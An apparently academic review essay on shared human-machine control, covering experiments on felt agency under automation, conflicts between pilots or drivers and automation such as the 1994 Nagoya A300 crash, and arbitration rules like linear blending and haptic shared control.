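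The students did not know about the help and may have mistakenly taken credit for it. Inoue and co-workers tested this in 2017 with a similar game. According to Pagliari and colleagues, Inoue's team told participants about the assistance beforehand, and felt control still rose with performance, even when participants learned that the assistance had caused the improvement. So people can feel more control with help even when they know about it. But knowing that a program sometimes filters commands is quite different from feeling a steering wheel turn against one's hands.

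Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which help becomes too much. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across the screen. The computer reduced or enlarged their error before showing them the cursor. If *c* is the bar's centre, *x* is where the joystick alone would put the cursor, and *L* is the level of automation, then the cursor appeared at

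$$x_{\text{shown}} = c + (1 - L)(x - c)$$

A positive *L* helps the person and a negative one hinders them. Two groups of 30 people rated their control and performance from 1 to 7 after each trial. One group was tested at levels up to 66 per cent and the other at levels of 80 per cent and above. Both groups also tried full manual control and full automation. The researchers did not mention the automation to either group.

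| Level of automation | Error shown when the real error is 100 pixels | Felt control, compared with manual | Rated performance, compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −66% | 166 pixels | Lower | Lower |
| −33% | 133 pixels | No reliable difference | Lower |
| 33% | 67 pixels | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | 34 pixels | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 20, 15 and 10 pixels | No reliable difference | Higher |
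| 95% | 5 pixels | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | 0 pixels | Lower | Higher |

Ueda and colleagues showed that a computer can remove up to nine tenths of a person's error before the person feels less in control than when working alone. Felt control was reliably higher than under manual control at only one level of automation, 33 per cent, so their conclusion that automation boosted the sense of agency until it exceeded 90 per cent is too strong.

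The design probably made the help hard to notice. The cursor stayed invisible for the first five seconds of each trial, so that participants wouldn't see it start moving without them, and it disappeared again if they stopped moving it for more than a second. Both precautions hid the kind of evidence that a driver would immediately feel through a motorised wheel. The help still became noticeable at the highest levels of assistance. People who saw almost no error had little to correct, so their hands wandered further from the bar's path and the cursor matched their movements less and less.

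### Whose goal does the machine serve?

One possible explanation for these differing findings is that people still feel in control when the machine serves their goal, but feel less in control when it visibly overrides their action or goal. The students whose mistakes the program discarded got what they wanted and rarely saw the program interfere. Yun's drivers also got what they wanted but could tell when the car steered for them.

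Most of the experiments can test only the half of this explanation that concerns actions. Berberian, Yun, Collier, Jobert, Wen and Inoue and their co-workers all varied the amount of help, or whether people knew about it, while the machine worked towards the outcome the person wanted. Zanatto's participants had no real goal for the computer to oppose. Ueda's hindering conditions come closer to testing the other half, because the computer pushed the cursor away from where people wanted it. At both 33 and 66 per cent, people felt less in control when the computer hindered them than when it helped them by the same proportion, so the direction of the intervention mattered as well as its size. But hindering also made people perform worse, which could have lowered their feeling of control even if they had no sense that the computer was working against them.

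*Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020) came closest to a real conflict of goals. Twenty-two people held a motorised handle and moved it to whichever of three targets lit up. In one block of trials, the handle briefly pushed them towards the right target shortly after they set off. In another it pushed towards a wrong target, and in a third it didn't push. The pushes were up to 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. People made errors in fewer than 3 per cent of trials, and the type of push did not affect how long they took, so differences in performance are unlikely to explain any difference in felt control.

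On a scale from 0 to 1, felt control averaged 0.76 with no push, 0.68 with a push towards the right target and 0.56 with a push towards a wrong target. Only the difference between no push and a wrong push was statistically reliable. The difference between right and wrong pushes, which matters most for the explanation, narrowly missed statistical significance. Endo and colleagues stress that people felt more agency when the force assisted them properly, but this is true only compared with a wrong push, since ratings were highest with no push.

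People estimated how long the cursor lagged behind the handle. On average, they underestimated the delay by 78 milliseconds with a correct push, 56 with no push and 47 with an incorrect one, but the type of push had no reliable overall effect, so these estimates are inconclusive.

Endo's participants won almost every disagreement with the machine, yet they felt less in control than when it did nothing. The winners in van der Wel's game, by contrast, felt as much in control as students who had agreed from the start. A likely reason for the difference is that the machine pushed directly on participants' hands, while van der Wel's students each had their own joystick. If so, a driver could overrule a lane-centring motor every time and still feel less in control. An experiment that gave right and wrong pushes to a larger group would be a better basis for this claim than a trend among 22 people.

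Automation also seems able to lower the feeling of control even when it serves the right goal. In 2017, Tanimoto and co-workers studied people operating a construction machine remotely. According to Wen's 2019 review, one form of assistance combined the operator's trajectory with an ideal one. It improved performance, and operators felt about as much in control as when working manually. Another form helped them reach the goal instead of assisting with the trajectory, and their feeling of control dropped sharply. Both forms served the same purpose, but only the first kept the machine's movement close to the operator's own.

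This may help explain why Collier's robot arm lowered felt control while Ueda's cursor at first did not. The arm steered towards an end point, whereas the cursor moved largely as the person's hand did until the automation became very strong. In Pacherie's terms, the automation matched the person's distal intention in both cases, but the arm departed from their motor intention more often.

With household robots, the feeling of control can depend heavily on whose plan the robot carries out. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate their sense of agency as users of robots with four levels of autonomy. The ratings depended most on whether the robot acted autonomously and whether a third party helped program or operate it. A robot that the user had programmed preserved the sense of agency well, even though it acted on its own. Such a robot carries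 out the user's own plan, so it has little to override. People's preference for robots that put the user's control first was significantly stronger for risky tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

Some results don't fit the explanation. In experiments by Le and colleagues, participants had the same goal as their virtual partner, Bobby, yet they felt less in control when he could step in, even on trials where he did not.

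The explanation also depends heavily on the word "visibly", and it becomes circular if an intervention counts as visible only because felt control fell. Collier's participants could usually tell two levels of help apart when α differed by 0.2 or more, which at least provides an independent check. A proper test would have the machine push equally hard towards the right or the wrong target, and would separately vary whether the person could feel the push. None of these experiments did this.

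### Simpler explanations

Success alone can raise the feeling of control, without any help from a machine. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot past obstacles to a square that kept switching unpredictably between white and blue. Success depended on the square's colour when the dot arrived, so successful and failed trials felt almost identical until the end. People still said they had been more in control of the dot when they succeeded.

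Ratings of control therefore partly reflect how well the task went. When a machine shares a person's goal, it usually also makes success more likely, which could raise felt control even if the person never considers what the machine is trying to do. This is a serious alternative explanation for the results of the dot game. It is a weaker explanation for the results with Collier's robot arm, where performance improved but felt control fell, and with Ueda's highest levels of automation, where people rated their performance higher than ever but their control lower.

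Pagliari and colleagues suggest that felt control depends on how much control remains with the person, whatever the level of automation. This fits the results for Berberian's autopilot and for full automation in Ueda's task, but not those for Ueda's participants at 90 per cent automation. Nor does it fit Wen's students, who lost around 42 per cent of their control on average and felt no less in control.

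A machine can also raise the feeling of control by responding to people in ways that have nothing to do with the task. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked 24 people to press a key to brake a moving circle so that it stopped near a goal. In 90 of every 105 trials, the circle stopped near the goal by itself, whatever they pressed, and participants knew that such trials existed. In half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key. They rated their control over stopping it at 6.08 out of 10 on average with the flash, compared with 5.82 without it. The circle stopped no closer to the goal when it flashed, so better performance can't explain the increase.

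The flash raised the ratings only when it came from the circle and followed the key press. Random flashes lowered the ratings, and in a second experiment a flash from another object did not raise them. Although the increase was only about a quarter of a point, it occurred when the key had no effect on where the circle stopped. Even without the flash, the ratings were only about a point lower than on trials where the key did apply the brake.

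No single factor explains all of these results. People seem to feel in control when they get the outcome they wanted and the machine's behaviour follows their own closely enough. A machine working toward the wrong goal will often meet neither condition. Even when the goal is right, the machine's behaviour can still differ too much from the person's.

### From a dot on a screen to a driver in a car

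In their 2019 review, Wen and colleagues applied van der Wel's we-mode to driving. They argue that being in a we-mode with the car "may be essential" for drivers to keep their sense of agency while it assists them, though their conclusion suggests more strongly that it "is essential". To make this possible, the system should leave the driver some control, detect what the driver intends, and help bring it about.

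The evidence doesn't get any stronger in between. The review also groups van der Wel's followers with people who lost an open conflict, which points designers of driving automation towards the wrong remedy, letting the driver make the decisions. That would be the answer if followers felt less control simply because they followed. But the large drop came when students had to abandon a target they were already trying to reach, so a better design would try to avoid forcing a driver to give way halfway through a manoeuvre.

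The review also does not describe any test of whether drivers enter a we-mode with a car, so the we-mode in driving is still an analogy to two students using joysticks. Van der Wel inferred the we-mode from the fact that students felt more in control when their *partner's* movements were smooth. Researchers could look for the same pattern in a simulator by varying how smoothly the motor turns the wheel.

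The practical advice doesn't depend on whether people feel part of a "we" with the automation. The students in the 2015 dot game didn't know they had any help, so they can hardly have felt that way about the program. They felt more in control because the dot went where they wanted, which is reason enough to build a car that works out what the driver intends. The review sensibly warns that recognising the intention is not enough, because a car that then carries out the whole manoeuvre itself may still leave the driver feeling less in control. Tanimoto's results with construction machines fit this warning.

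Pagliari and colleagues write that, "in a driving automation experiment", Wen and colleagues found that a driver's sense of agency can remain high if the automated partner shares the driver's intention and the two perform well together. They cite the 2019 review, which contains no experiment of its own. Their description most resembles the end of the review's section on joint control, which draws on studies in which people tracked targets with joysticks and steered dots with keys, but nobody drove. A reader who saw only Pagliari and colleagues' description would reasonably think that someone had tested the claim in a car.

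Yun's is the driving experiment that the review describes as measuring the sense of agency directly, and it found that assistance lowered that sense. However, Pagliari and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Wen and co-workers, which reported that assistance with slowing down reduced the trade-off between the sense of agency and driving performance. Drivers may accept help with braking more easily than help with steering because it does not turn the wheel against their hands, but this is speculation.

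Other studies in the review measured what drivers did, so they don't show that drivers felt less in control. In one, the link between where drivers looked and how they steered weakened as the level of automation rose. In another, people braked more slowly in an emergency when they had been using cruise control, and the delay was greater for older drivers. Wen and colleagues think the first result may reflect a loss of motivation to control the car, but they attribute the second mainly to drivers being unprepared to brake and having to switch tasks.

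One proposed way to measure the feeling of control without interrupting the driver is to introduce a tiny error into the car's movement and see whether the driver corrects it. A driver who still feels in control and is monitoring the car should respond. This would be a neat test, although a sleepy driver who felt fully in control might fail it.

Drivers' past experience may also affect how much control they feel. The review describes an experiment by van der Wel and co-workers in which people learned a new movement skill alone or in pairs. Those who learned alone felt no less in control when they later worked with a partner. Those who started with a partner felt much more in control when they later worked alone, although they performed no better. If this held for cars, people who learned to drive with assistance might feel more in control when they switched it off, while experienced manual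 drivers might feel little loss of control when they switched it on. However, Yun's drivers did report a loss, so results from human pairs may not apply to cars.

*Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026), a more recent simulator study, investigated how transfers of control between 33 participants and a Level 3 car affected the participants' sense of agency. It also measured how dangerous the transfers seemed, how much participants trusted the car, and whether they agreed with its decisions to hand over control. In this kind of traded control, the driver and the car don't steer at the same time, but they can still conflict if the car hands over at a moment the driver would not have chosen.

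Asking people whether they agreed is clearly better than assuming they did, but it doesn't establish whether disagreement lowers the feeling of control. A driver may instead judge the car's decision to be bad because they feel out of control. Researchers could avoid this problem by borrowing van der Wel's method. Drivers would say in advance where on the route they wanted to take over, and the car would hand over control there on some drives and somewhere else on others.

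## How do mismatched intentions take actual control away from the operator?

When Endo's motorised handle pushed people towards the wrong target, they felt less in control but kept nearly all of their actual control. In an aircraft or a car, a conflict with the automation can take away actual control too.

### Where a conflict can start

*A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* (Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink, 2016) identifies five possible sources of conflict between a person and a machine. The driving examples below are invented.

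- **Intent:** The driver wants to take the exit, while the lane-centring system is set to follow the motorway.
- **Information gathering:** Both are set to avoid obstacles, but only the driver has detected the ladder lying in the lane.
- **Information processing:** The driver and the camera both pick up a dark line on the road. The driver recognises it as a tar repair, but the software classifies it as a lane marking and steers along it.
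- **Decision-making:** Both have correctly identified a cyclist ahead. The driver decides to pull out and overtake, while the software plans to stay behind.
- **Action implementation:** Both are about to overtake, but the driver begins a wide, gentle curve before the software begins a tighter one.

In every example the driver feels the wheel push back, so the push alone doesn't reveal what the disagreement is about.

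Itoh and colleagues also point out that conflict is a nuisance and makes performance worse when the person is right, but is desirable when the machine is right, because it can warn, help or overrule the person. If a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a motorcycle alongside, resistance from the wheel might prevent a crash. But nobody in the car may know at the time whether the driver or the machine is right, and a motor strong enough to protect the motorcyclist could also keep the driver from steering round a ladder in the road.

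Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, define a conflict by its effect: one party's action tends to take the system to one state, and the other party's action tends to take it to a different one. Suppose two parties control an aircraft's height. If it is at 4,000 feet and one wants to climb to 6,000 while the other wants to descend to 2,000, their goals contradict each other, which is a logical conflict. If both want to be at 5,000 feet, but one estimates the present height at 6,000 and the other at 4,000, they have a knowledge conflict. (A physical conflict arises when independent goals compete for a limited resource, such as engine thrust.)

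In both altitude examples, one party pushes the nose down while the other pulls it up. An accurate altimeter would resolve the knowledge conflict but not the logical one.

### Automation surprise and mode confusion

Pilots often discover a knowledge conflict only when the aircraft does something unexpected. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) defines automation surprises as situations in which the automatic flight system surprises the crew by acting or failing to act. The paper draws on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots, who asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

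According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilots don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The crew's understanding can diverge from the machine's behaviour well before anyone notices. Crews generally notice when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays that show the automation's status, and by then they may not have enough time to recover.

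Many surprises begin with mode confusion. A pilot who is mistaken about the operating mode can give a sensible command and get the wrong result. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces such problems to three difficulties: identifying the current mode, understanding how the machine behaves in it, and predicting that behaviour. A pilot who knows the name of the mode may still be unable to understand or predict what the machine does in it.

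Cars can also respond differently to similar inputs. Some systems require drivers to apply a little force to the wheel to show they are paying attention, but too much force switches the automation off. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver describes how hard it can be to "not accidentally disengage Autopilot" while showing that their hands are on the wheel. The driver wants to keep the automation on, but the car responds as if the driver meant to take over.

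Most breakdowns of this sort end harmlessly. Woods and Sarter credit much of this to pilots' expertise, and think accidents also require several other problems, such as fatigue, weak teamwork or an unusual situation. They also observe that awkward automation requires the most attention when the crew has the least to spare, because trouble increases the monitoring and communication needed.

### Is the operator's model good enough?

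Airliner software has too many states for pilots to remember, so they use a simpler model of it. This works as long as the model leaves out nothing that matters. In 2002 Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a formal test for whether a model meets that condition.

The test needs a description of the machine's states and of the events that move it from one to another. It needs the same for the operator's model, together with a list of the differences between states that matter for the task. The analyst then runs the machine and the model side by side through every possible sequence of events. If *m* is the machine's state, *u* is the state in the operator's model, and *c* is the category that matters for the task, the model must satisfy

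$$c(m) = c(u) \quad \text{for every reachable pair } (m, u)$$

The model also fails if it omits a relevant change the machine can make, or includes one the machine can't. It can otherwise be much simpler than the machine.

Pizziol and colleagues analyse an example from an incident with an MD-88 airliner. The pilot set a target altitude, which armed a function called altitude capture. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode that would level it off smoothly, and the capture function was no longer armed. The pilot then selected vertical-speed mode, which makes the aircraft climb at a constant rate. This cancelled the levelling-off, and since nothing was armed to restart it, the aircraft climbed through the target altitude and the pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

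A simplified version needs four machine states:

| Machine's state | Aircraft nears the target | Pilot selects vertical speed | Aircraft reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, capture armed | Changes to levelling off | No change of state | – |
| Levelling off | – | Changes to climbing, capture not armed | Changes to level |
| Climbing, capture not armed | No change | No change | Keeps climbing |
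| Level | – | – | – |

The table covers only the climb, so it leaves out what happens if the pilot presses the button after the aircraft is level.

Suppose the pilot's model has only two states, "climbing to the target" and "level at the target", and treats the vertical-speed button as a way to change the rate of climb. The category that matters is whether the aircraft will stop at the target. If the pilot presses the button early, the machine goes through these states:

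$$\text{armed} \xrightarrow{\text{press}} \text{armed} \rightarrow \text{levelling off} \rightarrow \text{level}$$

If the pilot presses it a few seconds later, they are different:

$$\text{armed} \rightarrow \text{levelling off} \xrightarrow{\text{press}} \text{not armed} \rightarrow \text{still climbing}$$

The pilot's model doesn't distinguish between these sequences. In both, it goes from "climbing to the target" to "level at the target", and the press changes only the rate of climb. After the late press, the machine is in the state "climbing, capture not armed", while the pilot's model is in "climbing to the target". The model fails the test at the moment of the press, well before the aircraft passes the target, because it wrongly predicts that the aircraft will level off there.

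To pass, the model needs separate states for levelling off and for climbing with nothing armed. The cockpit must also show clearly when the aircraft starts levelling off, because the autopilot makes that change without any action by the pilot.

The test applies to a model written on paper, so it can't show whether a tired pilot will remember the model. It doesn't test goals either. A pilot with a perfect model might still want to descend while the autopilot is set to climb, although they would at least know how to stop the climb.

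Pizziol and colleagues use another formal method, the Petri net, which represents each party's possible states and actions as a network. In the MD-88 case, the autopilot's part of the network reaches a dead end when the aircraft arrives at the target altitude, because no step from there can lead to level flight. They suggest that software could detect conflicts by searching for such dead ends.

The second example happened by chance in July 2011, during a trial of a small uncrewed helicopter called Ressac. Ressac was flying to the first of three waypoints when rain began, and a safety pilot took over manually to land it. The software had no information about the switch that gave the safety pilot control. On the way down, the safety pilot unintentionally flew over the first waypoint, so the software marked that leg as complete. When the rain stopped and the autopilot resumed, Ressac headed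 for the second waypoint. The operators had expected it to head for the first, so they thought something had failed and began to panic.

Everyone was following the same flight plan, so the conflict was in their knowledge of which leg came next. About a dozen other team members were checking the flight or doing other tasks, and nobody in the team interpreted the helicopter's behaviour correctly. The incident shows that people with the right goal, expert knowledge and plenty of colleagues can still misread a machine that is working normally, although an accidental observation can't show how often such conflicts occur.

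### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, crashed while trying to land at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the approach from the flight recorders. The first mistake came 100 seconds before the impact.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb. The lever was just below the thrust lever knobs and moved in the same direction as a pilot's fingers closing around them. Thrust increased and the aircraft drifted above its descent path. The captain noticed at once and told the first officer to "disengage it", but the crew kept trying to land.

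Thirteen seconds after the lever was triggered, one pilot switched on both autopilots. The commission couldn't determine which pilot, but it thinks the crew probably meant to select landing mode and have the autopilots return the aircraft to its descent path. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began commanding a climb while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend.

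An airliner's tail can raise or lower the nose in two ways. The pilot's control wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged flaps at the back of the horizontal stabiliser. The whole stabiliser can also tilt, which pilots call trimming. On this aircraft, the first officer could overpower the autopilots' control of the elevators, but the autopilots still controlled the stabiliser. In the table, a more negative stabiliser angle pushes the nose up more strongly.

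| Seconds after the lever | What happened | Elevators, nose-down | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer triggers the lever at about 1,070 feet | 0° to 1° just before | −5.3° |
| 13 | A pilot engages both autopilots | 3.5° | −5.3° |
| About 31 | The stabiliser reaches its nose-up limit | 8.5° | −12.3° |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects both autopilots | Still nose-down | −12.3° |
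| 52 | An automatic protection function increases thrust | 9.9° | −12.3° |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes fully forward | Close to the limit | −12.3° |

### Why pushing harder made things worse

The first officer's pushing cancelled the effect of the stabiliser for a while, so the aircraft did not climb as the autopilots required. They responded by tilting the stabiliser further. In a much simplified form, the trim changes at the rate

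$$\frac{ds}{dt} = r(\gamma^* - \gamma)$$

where *s* is the amount of nose-up trim, γ* is the angle of climb that the autopilots are working towards, γ is the aircraft's actual angle of climb or descent, and *r* is a constant. As long as the first officer kept the aircraft from climbing, γ stayed below γ* and the nose-up trim kept increasing. Pushing harder could only keep the gap open until the stabiliser reached its limit.

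The first officer was also using the weaker control, the elevators. The stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, and a degree of stabiliser movement has a much greater effect than a degree of elevator movement. By the time the stabiliser stopped moving, the nose was rising even though he was still pushing. He had tried the trim switch on the control wheel, probably to relieve the force, but it didn't work with the autopilots engaged.

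When he disconnected them, the stabiliser stayed where it was. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. Eight seconds after he disconnected them, the aircraft's steep angle to the airflow activated a function called alpha floor, which increases thrust to prevent a stall. With the stabiliser at its limit, the extra thrust raised the nose even further.

The captain then took over, pushed the wheel to its forward limit and reduced thrust, but the aircraft kept climbing. He gave up the landing and applied full thrust, which steepened the climb. The nose reached almost 53 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft slowed, stalled and fell. The captain had used the trim switch only in short bursts, so the commission concluded that he didn't know the stabiliser's position.

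The pilot's hands were on the wheel throughout the last 42 seconds, and the elevators responded to his inputs. But for the crucial part of that time he had almost no actual control over the aircraft's pitch, because even the largest possible push wasn't enough to lower the nose.

The commission criticised the design for allowing the pilots and autopilots to give opposing inputs at once without any warning. Airbus had already issued a modification after three serious incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which crews and automatic flight systems had worked against each other. The modification added a simple arbitration rule: above 400 feet, the autopilots would disconnect in go-around mode if a pilot pushed or pulled on the controls with more than 15 kilograms of force. Airbus classed it as "recommended" rather than "mandatory", and China Airlines decided to install it whenever a flight computer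 needed repair. None had needed repair by the day of the accident. The commission thinks the modification would have kept the aircraft from getting so badly out of trim.

### Different goals or missing knowledge?

The crew wanted to land, while the autopilots were working towards a climb. This is a logical conflict in Pizziol and colleagues' terms and a conflict of intent in Itoh's framework. The crew also lacked some essential knowledge, so the different goals alone do not explain the crash.

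The crew knew which mode the aircraft was in. The captain told the first officer 25 and 40 seconds after the lever was triggered that it was in go-around mode. But they seem not to have known how to leave that mode or what it was doing to the stabiliser. To cancel it, a pilot had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode, and selecting landing mode directly did not cancel it. The commission thinks the crew probably just used the landing-mode button.

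The aircraft's manual explained that choosing a new vertical mode would make the words "go around" disappear from the display, but not that part of the go-around function would remain active until the pilot also chose a new lateral mode. A crew could follow the manual, see the words disappear and wrongly believe that the function was completely off. The manual warned against overriding the autopilot in go-around mode, but it also described overriding as a protection against a faulty autopilot and didn't explain how to tell when this was appropriate.

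The first officer could feel that something was wrong, since the force on the wheel must have been unusually strong. He was slow to report it, and the captain, who was giving him one instruction after another, couldn't feel the force until he took over. A pilot could tell from the force that something was opposing him, but not that the stabiliser was moving. Two indicators and two turning wheels beside the pilots showed its movement, but the commission found that the aircraft didn't alert pilots to it properly.

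The accident seems to have needed both the difference in goals and the crew's ignorance of the trim. If the crew had wanted to go around, their ignorance would probably have done no harm, because they and the autopilots would both have been raising the nose. A crew that wanted to land but understood the trim could have disconnected the autopilots early and trimmed the nose back down. In Hoc's terms, the crew's meta-cooperation was weak, because they had a poor model of the autopilots.

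The conflict of goals with the autopilots also ended well before the crash, when the first officer disconnected them with 56 seconds left. After that, the pilots were struggling against a stabiliser whose position no longer served any goal. Alpha floor then made matters worse, even though it was designed to avoid a stall, a goal the crew certainly shared. A shared goal is little protection if the machine's way of achieving it doesn't suit the state the aircraft is in.

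The Nagoya crash also complicates Itoh and colleagues' distinction between conflicts in which the person is right and those in which the machine is. Either a landing or a go-around would probably have been safe. The danger came from partly carrying out both. An automated system that checked only whether its own plan was safe would not have detected this danger.

### Drivers who waited for the car to act

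The pilots at Nagoya did a great deal, but it had too little effect. A driver can also lose control of the outcome by doing nothing, even when the steering and brakes would have worked. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, on a test track with 106 Volvo Cars employees.

Participants supervised a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 kilometres per hour. They knew they could steer or brake at any time. After 30 minutes of almost flawless driving, the vehicle in front swerved, revealing either a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

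In the first experiment, the test car braked automatically. The 30 participants received brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention. More than a third looked away from the road or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the next two experiments, the car neither braked nor steered to avoid the obstacle. The researchers added warnings for drivers who looked away and, in one group, also for those who took their hands off the wheel. They also trained the 60 drivers in the last experiment, explaining that the car could not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to avoid them.

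| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Short manual, attention reminders | 16 | 5 |
| Training, attention reminders | 30 | 7 |
| Training, attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | 30 | 9 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. The reminders got people to watch the road and hold the wheel, but the differences in crashes between the groups were not statistically reliable. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on-wheel group had their hands on the wheel leading up to the collision.

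Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Many drivers said they had trusted the car. One driver in the second experiment had been about to steer, but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been explaining their inaction.

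The mismatch arose because the drivers thought the car intended to avoid the bag, when it actually intended to follow the lane and the vehicle in front. Their goals didn't conflict, since the drivers didn't want to hit the bag and the software had no target that required hitting it. Nothing pushed against the drivers' hands to reveal their mistake. They might have recognised the problem more easily if the motor had steered towards the bag instead of carrying on as before.

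Half an hour of good driving seems to have persuaded some people more than the explicit training did. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared, and six of the 16 drivers let it drift. Even after this failure, nearly a third of the group hit the bag.

All five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment were looking at the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. Attention was relevant in the third experiment, however, where 38 per cent of those who crashed glanced away at some point in those five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who didn't. Expectation may also explain some of these glances, since a driver who is sure the car will cope has less reason to keep looking.

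The setting may have made people more willing to wait. They were on a closed track with a safety driver on board, and some thought that hitting the object probably wouldn't be dangerous. No group drove the same route manually, so the experiments can't show how many would have crashed without automation. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards significantly later with Level 2 automation than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. But their hands were off the wheel with the automation on, so the delay can't be attributed to their expectations alone.

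## How can a control system settle a disagreement with its user?

Every system in which a person and a machine steer together needs an arbitration rule, which combines their commands or chooses between them. Airbus's modification for the A300 used a simple rule in which a hard enough push by a pilot disconnected the autopilots. Engineers have devised many others. The rule determines who prevails, and it affects how much of the disagreement the person can notice and how much harm a wrong estimate by the machine can do.

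### Averaging the two commands

Linear blending, which Collier's robot arm used, sends the vehicle or robot a weighted average of the two commands:

$$u = (1 - \alpha)\,u_{\text{person}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{machine}}$$

As before, α is the machine's share. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes this formula as a de facto standard in shared control, especially for powered wheelchairs. Designers set α by rules of thumb, based on factors such as how reliable the person is or how smooth the movement should be. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) fixes it at 0.5, so the operator and robot contribute equally.

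Suppose a crate has fallen onto the road straight ahead, and a car must steer at least 4 degrees to either side to miss it. The driver steers 10 degrees left and the system 5 degrees right. With α at 0.5 and left counted as positive, the command is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 2.5$$

The car turns 2.5 degrees left and hits the crate, although either plan alone would have avoided it. Trautman pointed out that the average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that this can happen even when the obstacles are stationary, and that it can be very hard to predict when it will.

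Neither command prevails here. A driver who knew exactly what the system was doing could steer 25 degrees left to bring the blended command back to 10. But drivers can't feel the system's contribution in the wheel, and Abbink, Mulder and Boer argue in *Haptic shared control* (2011) that this makes it hard to work out when and how to disagree. The system's contribution also changes how the vehicle responds from one moment to the next, which probably weakens the driver's understanding of the vehicle. If the system's estimate is wrong, the error enters the command at the system's full weight, and the driver discovers it from where the vehicle goes.

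Trautman traces the problem to the order of the steps. The system picks its single best plan without considering what the person is doing, and only then averages the two. He proposes keeping several plans open and choosing one for safety, efficiency and agreement with the person together. In his model, the agreement between the person's command *h* and a plan *f* is

$$\psi = \exp\left(-\frac{(h - f)^2}{2\gamma}\right)$$

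where a smaller γ ties the machine more tightly to the person. In a simplified version of the crate example, the system rates steering 5 degrees right at 0.6 and steering 5 degrees left at 0.4. With γ at 100, multiplying each rating by its agreement with the driver's 10 degrees left gives about 0.19 for the right and 0.35 for the left. The system goes left with the driver, and the car misses the crate.

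Trautman proves that linear blending is a special case of this approach in which the system considers only one plan, and that blending in general does worse on the combined measure. The proof doesn't determine how to weigh agreement against safety, so somebody still has to choose γ. And if the software wrongly rates a plan as safe, agreeing with the driver won't correct the rating.

### Pushing on the same wheel

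In haptic shared control, the motor pulls the wheel towards the system's target angle like a spring. If the driver's arms act like a spring too, and the wheel has no self-centring force of its own, it settles at

$$\theta = \frac{k_d\,\theta_d + k_m\,\theta_m}{k_d + k_m}$$

where θ_d and θ_m are the angles that driver and motor are aiming for, and *k_d* and *k_m* are the stiffnesses of the arms and the motor. This is a weighted average again, with the motor's share equal to its part of the total stiffness. If the two are equally stiff, the wheel stops at 2.5 degrees left and the car still hits the crate.

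The driver can feel the motor resisting and change how much each of them influences the wheel. If the driver tenses their arms until they are three times as stiff as the motor, the wheel moves to 6.25 degrees left, which is enough. A driver who trusts the system can relax and let the motor lead. If designers keep the motor's force below what people can produce, a driver who pushes in time can prevail. When the software is wrong, the driver has to keep resisting the motor until the error passes.

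Under the 2018 guidelines by Abbink and colleagues, each party should perceive directly how the other is altering its intended action, without waiting to see it in the vehicle's movement. The machine should also leave the person enough time and ability to influence its actions in a conflict.

A stiffer motor keeps the car closer to the system's path but makes it harder for the driver to overrule the system. Abbink, Mulder and Boer review a study by Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie in which haptic assistance improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and reduced visual demand on drivers by about 29 per cent. Designers mostly seem to have found suitable forces by trial and error. In 2018, Abbink and colleagues admitted that researchers, themselves included, had usually tested such systems on the tasks they were designed for, which may make the systems look better than they are.

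Some conflict arises because the controller follows a badly chosen path. In *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018) had 16 people drive round bends in a simulator at 24 metres per second. An older controller steered towards a point in the centre of the road a little way ahead. The new one followed a path fitted to how people actually drive, and applied some of the steering torque for each bend in advance instead of only correcting errors. They counted a conflict whenever the driver and the motor pushed in opposite directions.

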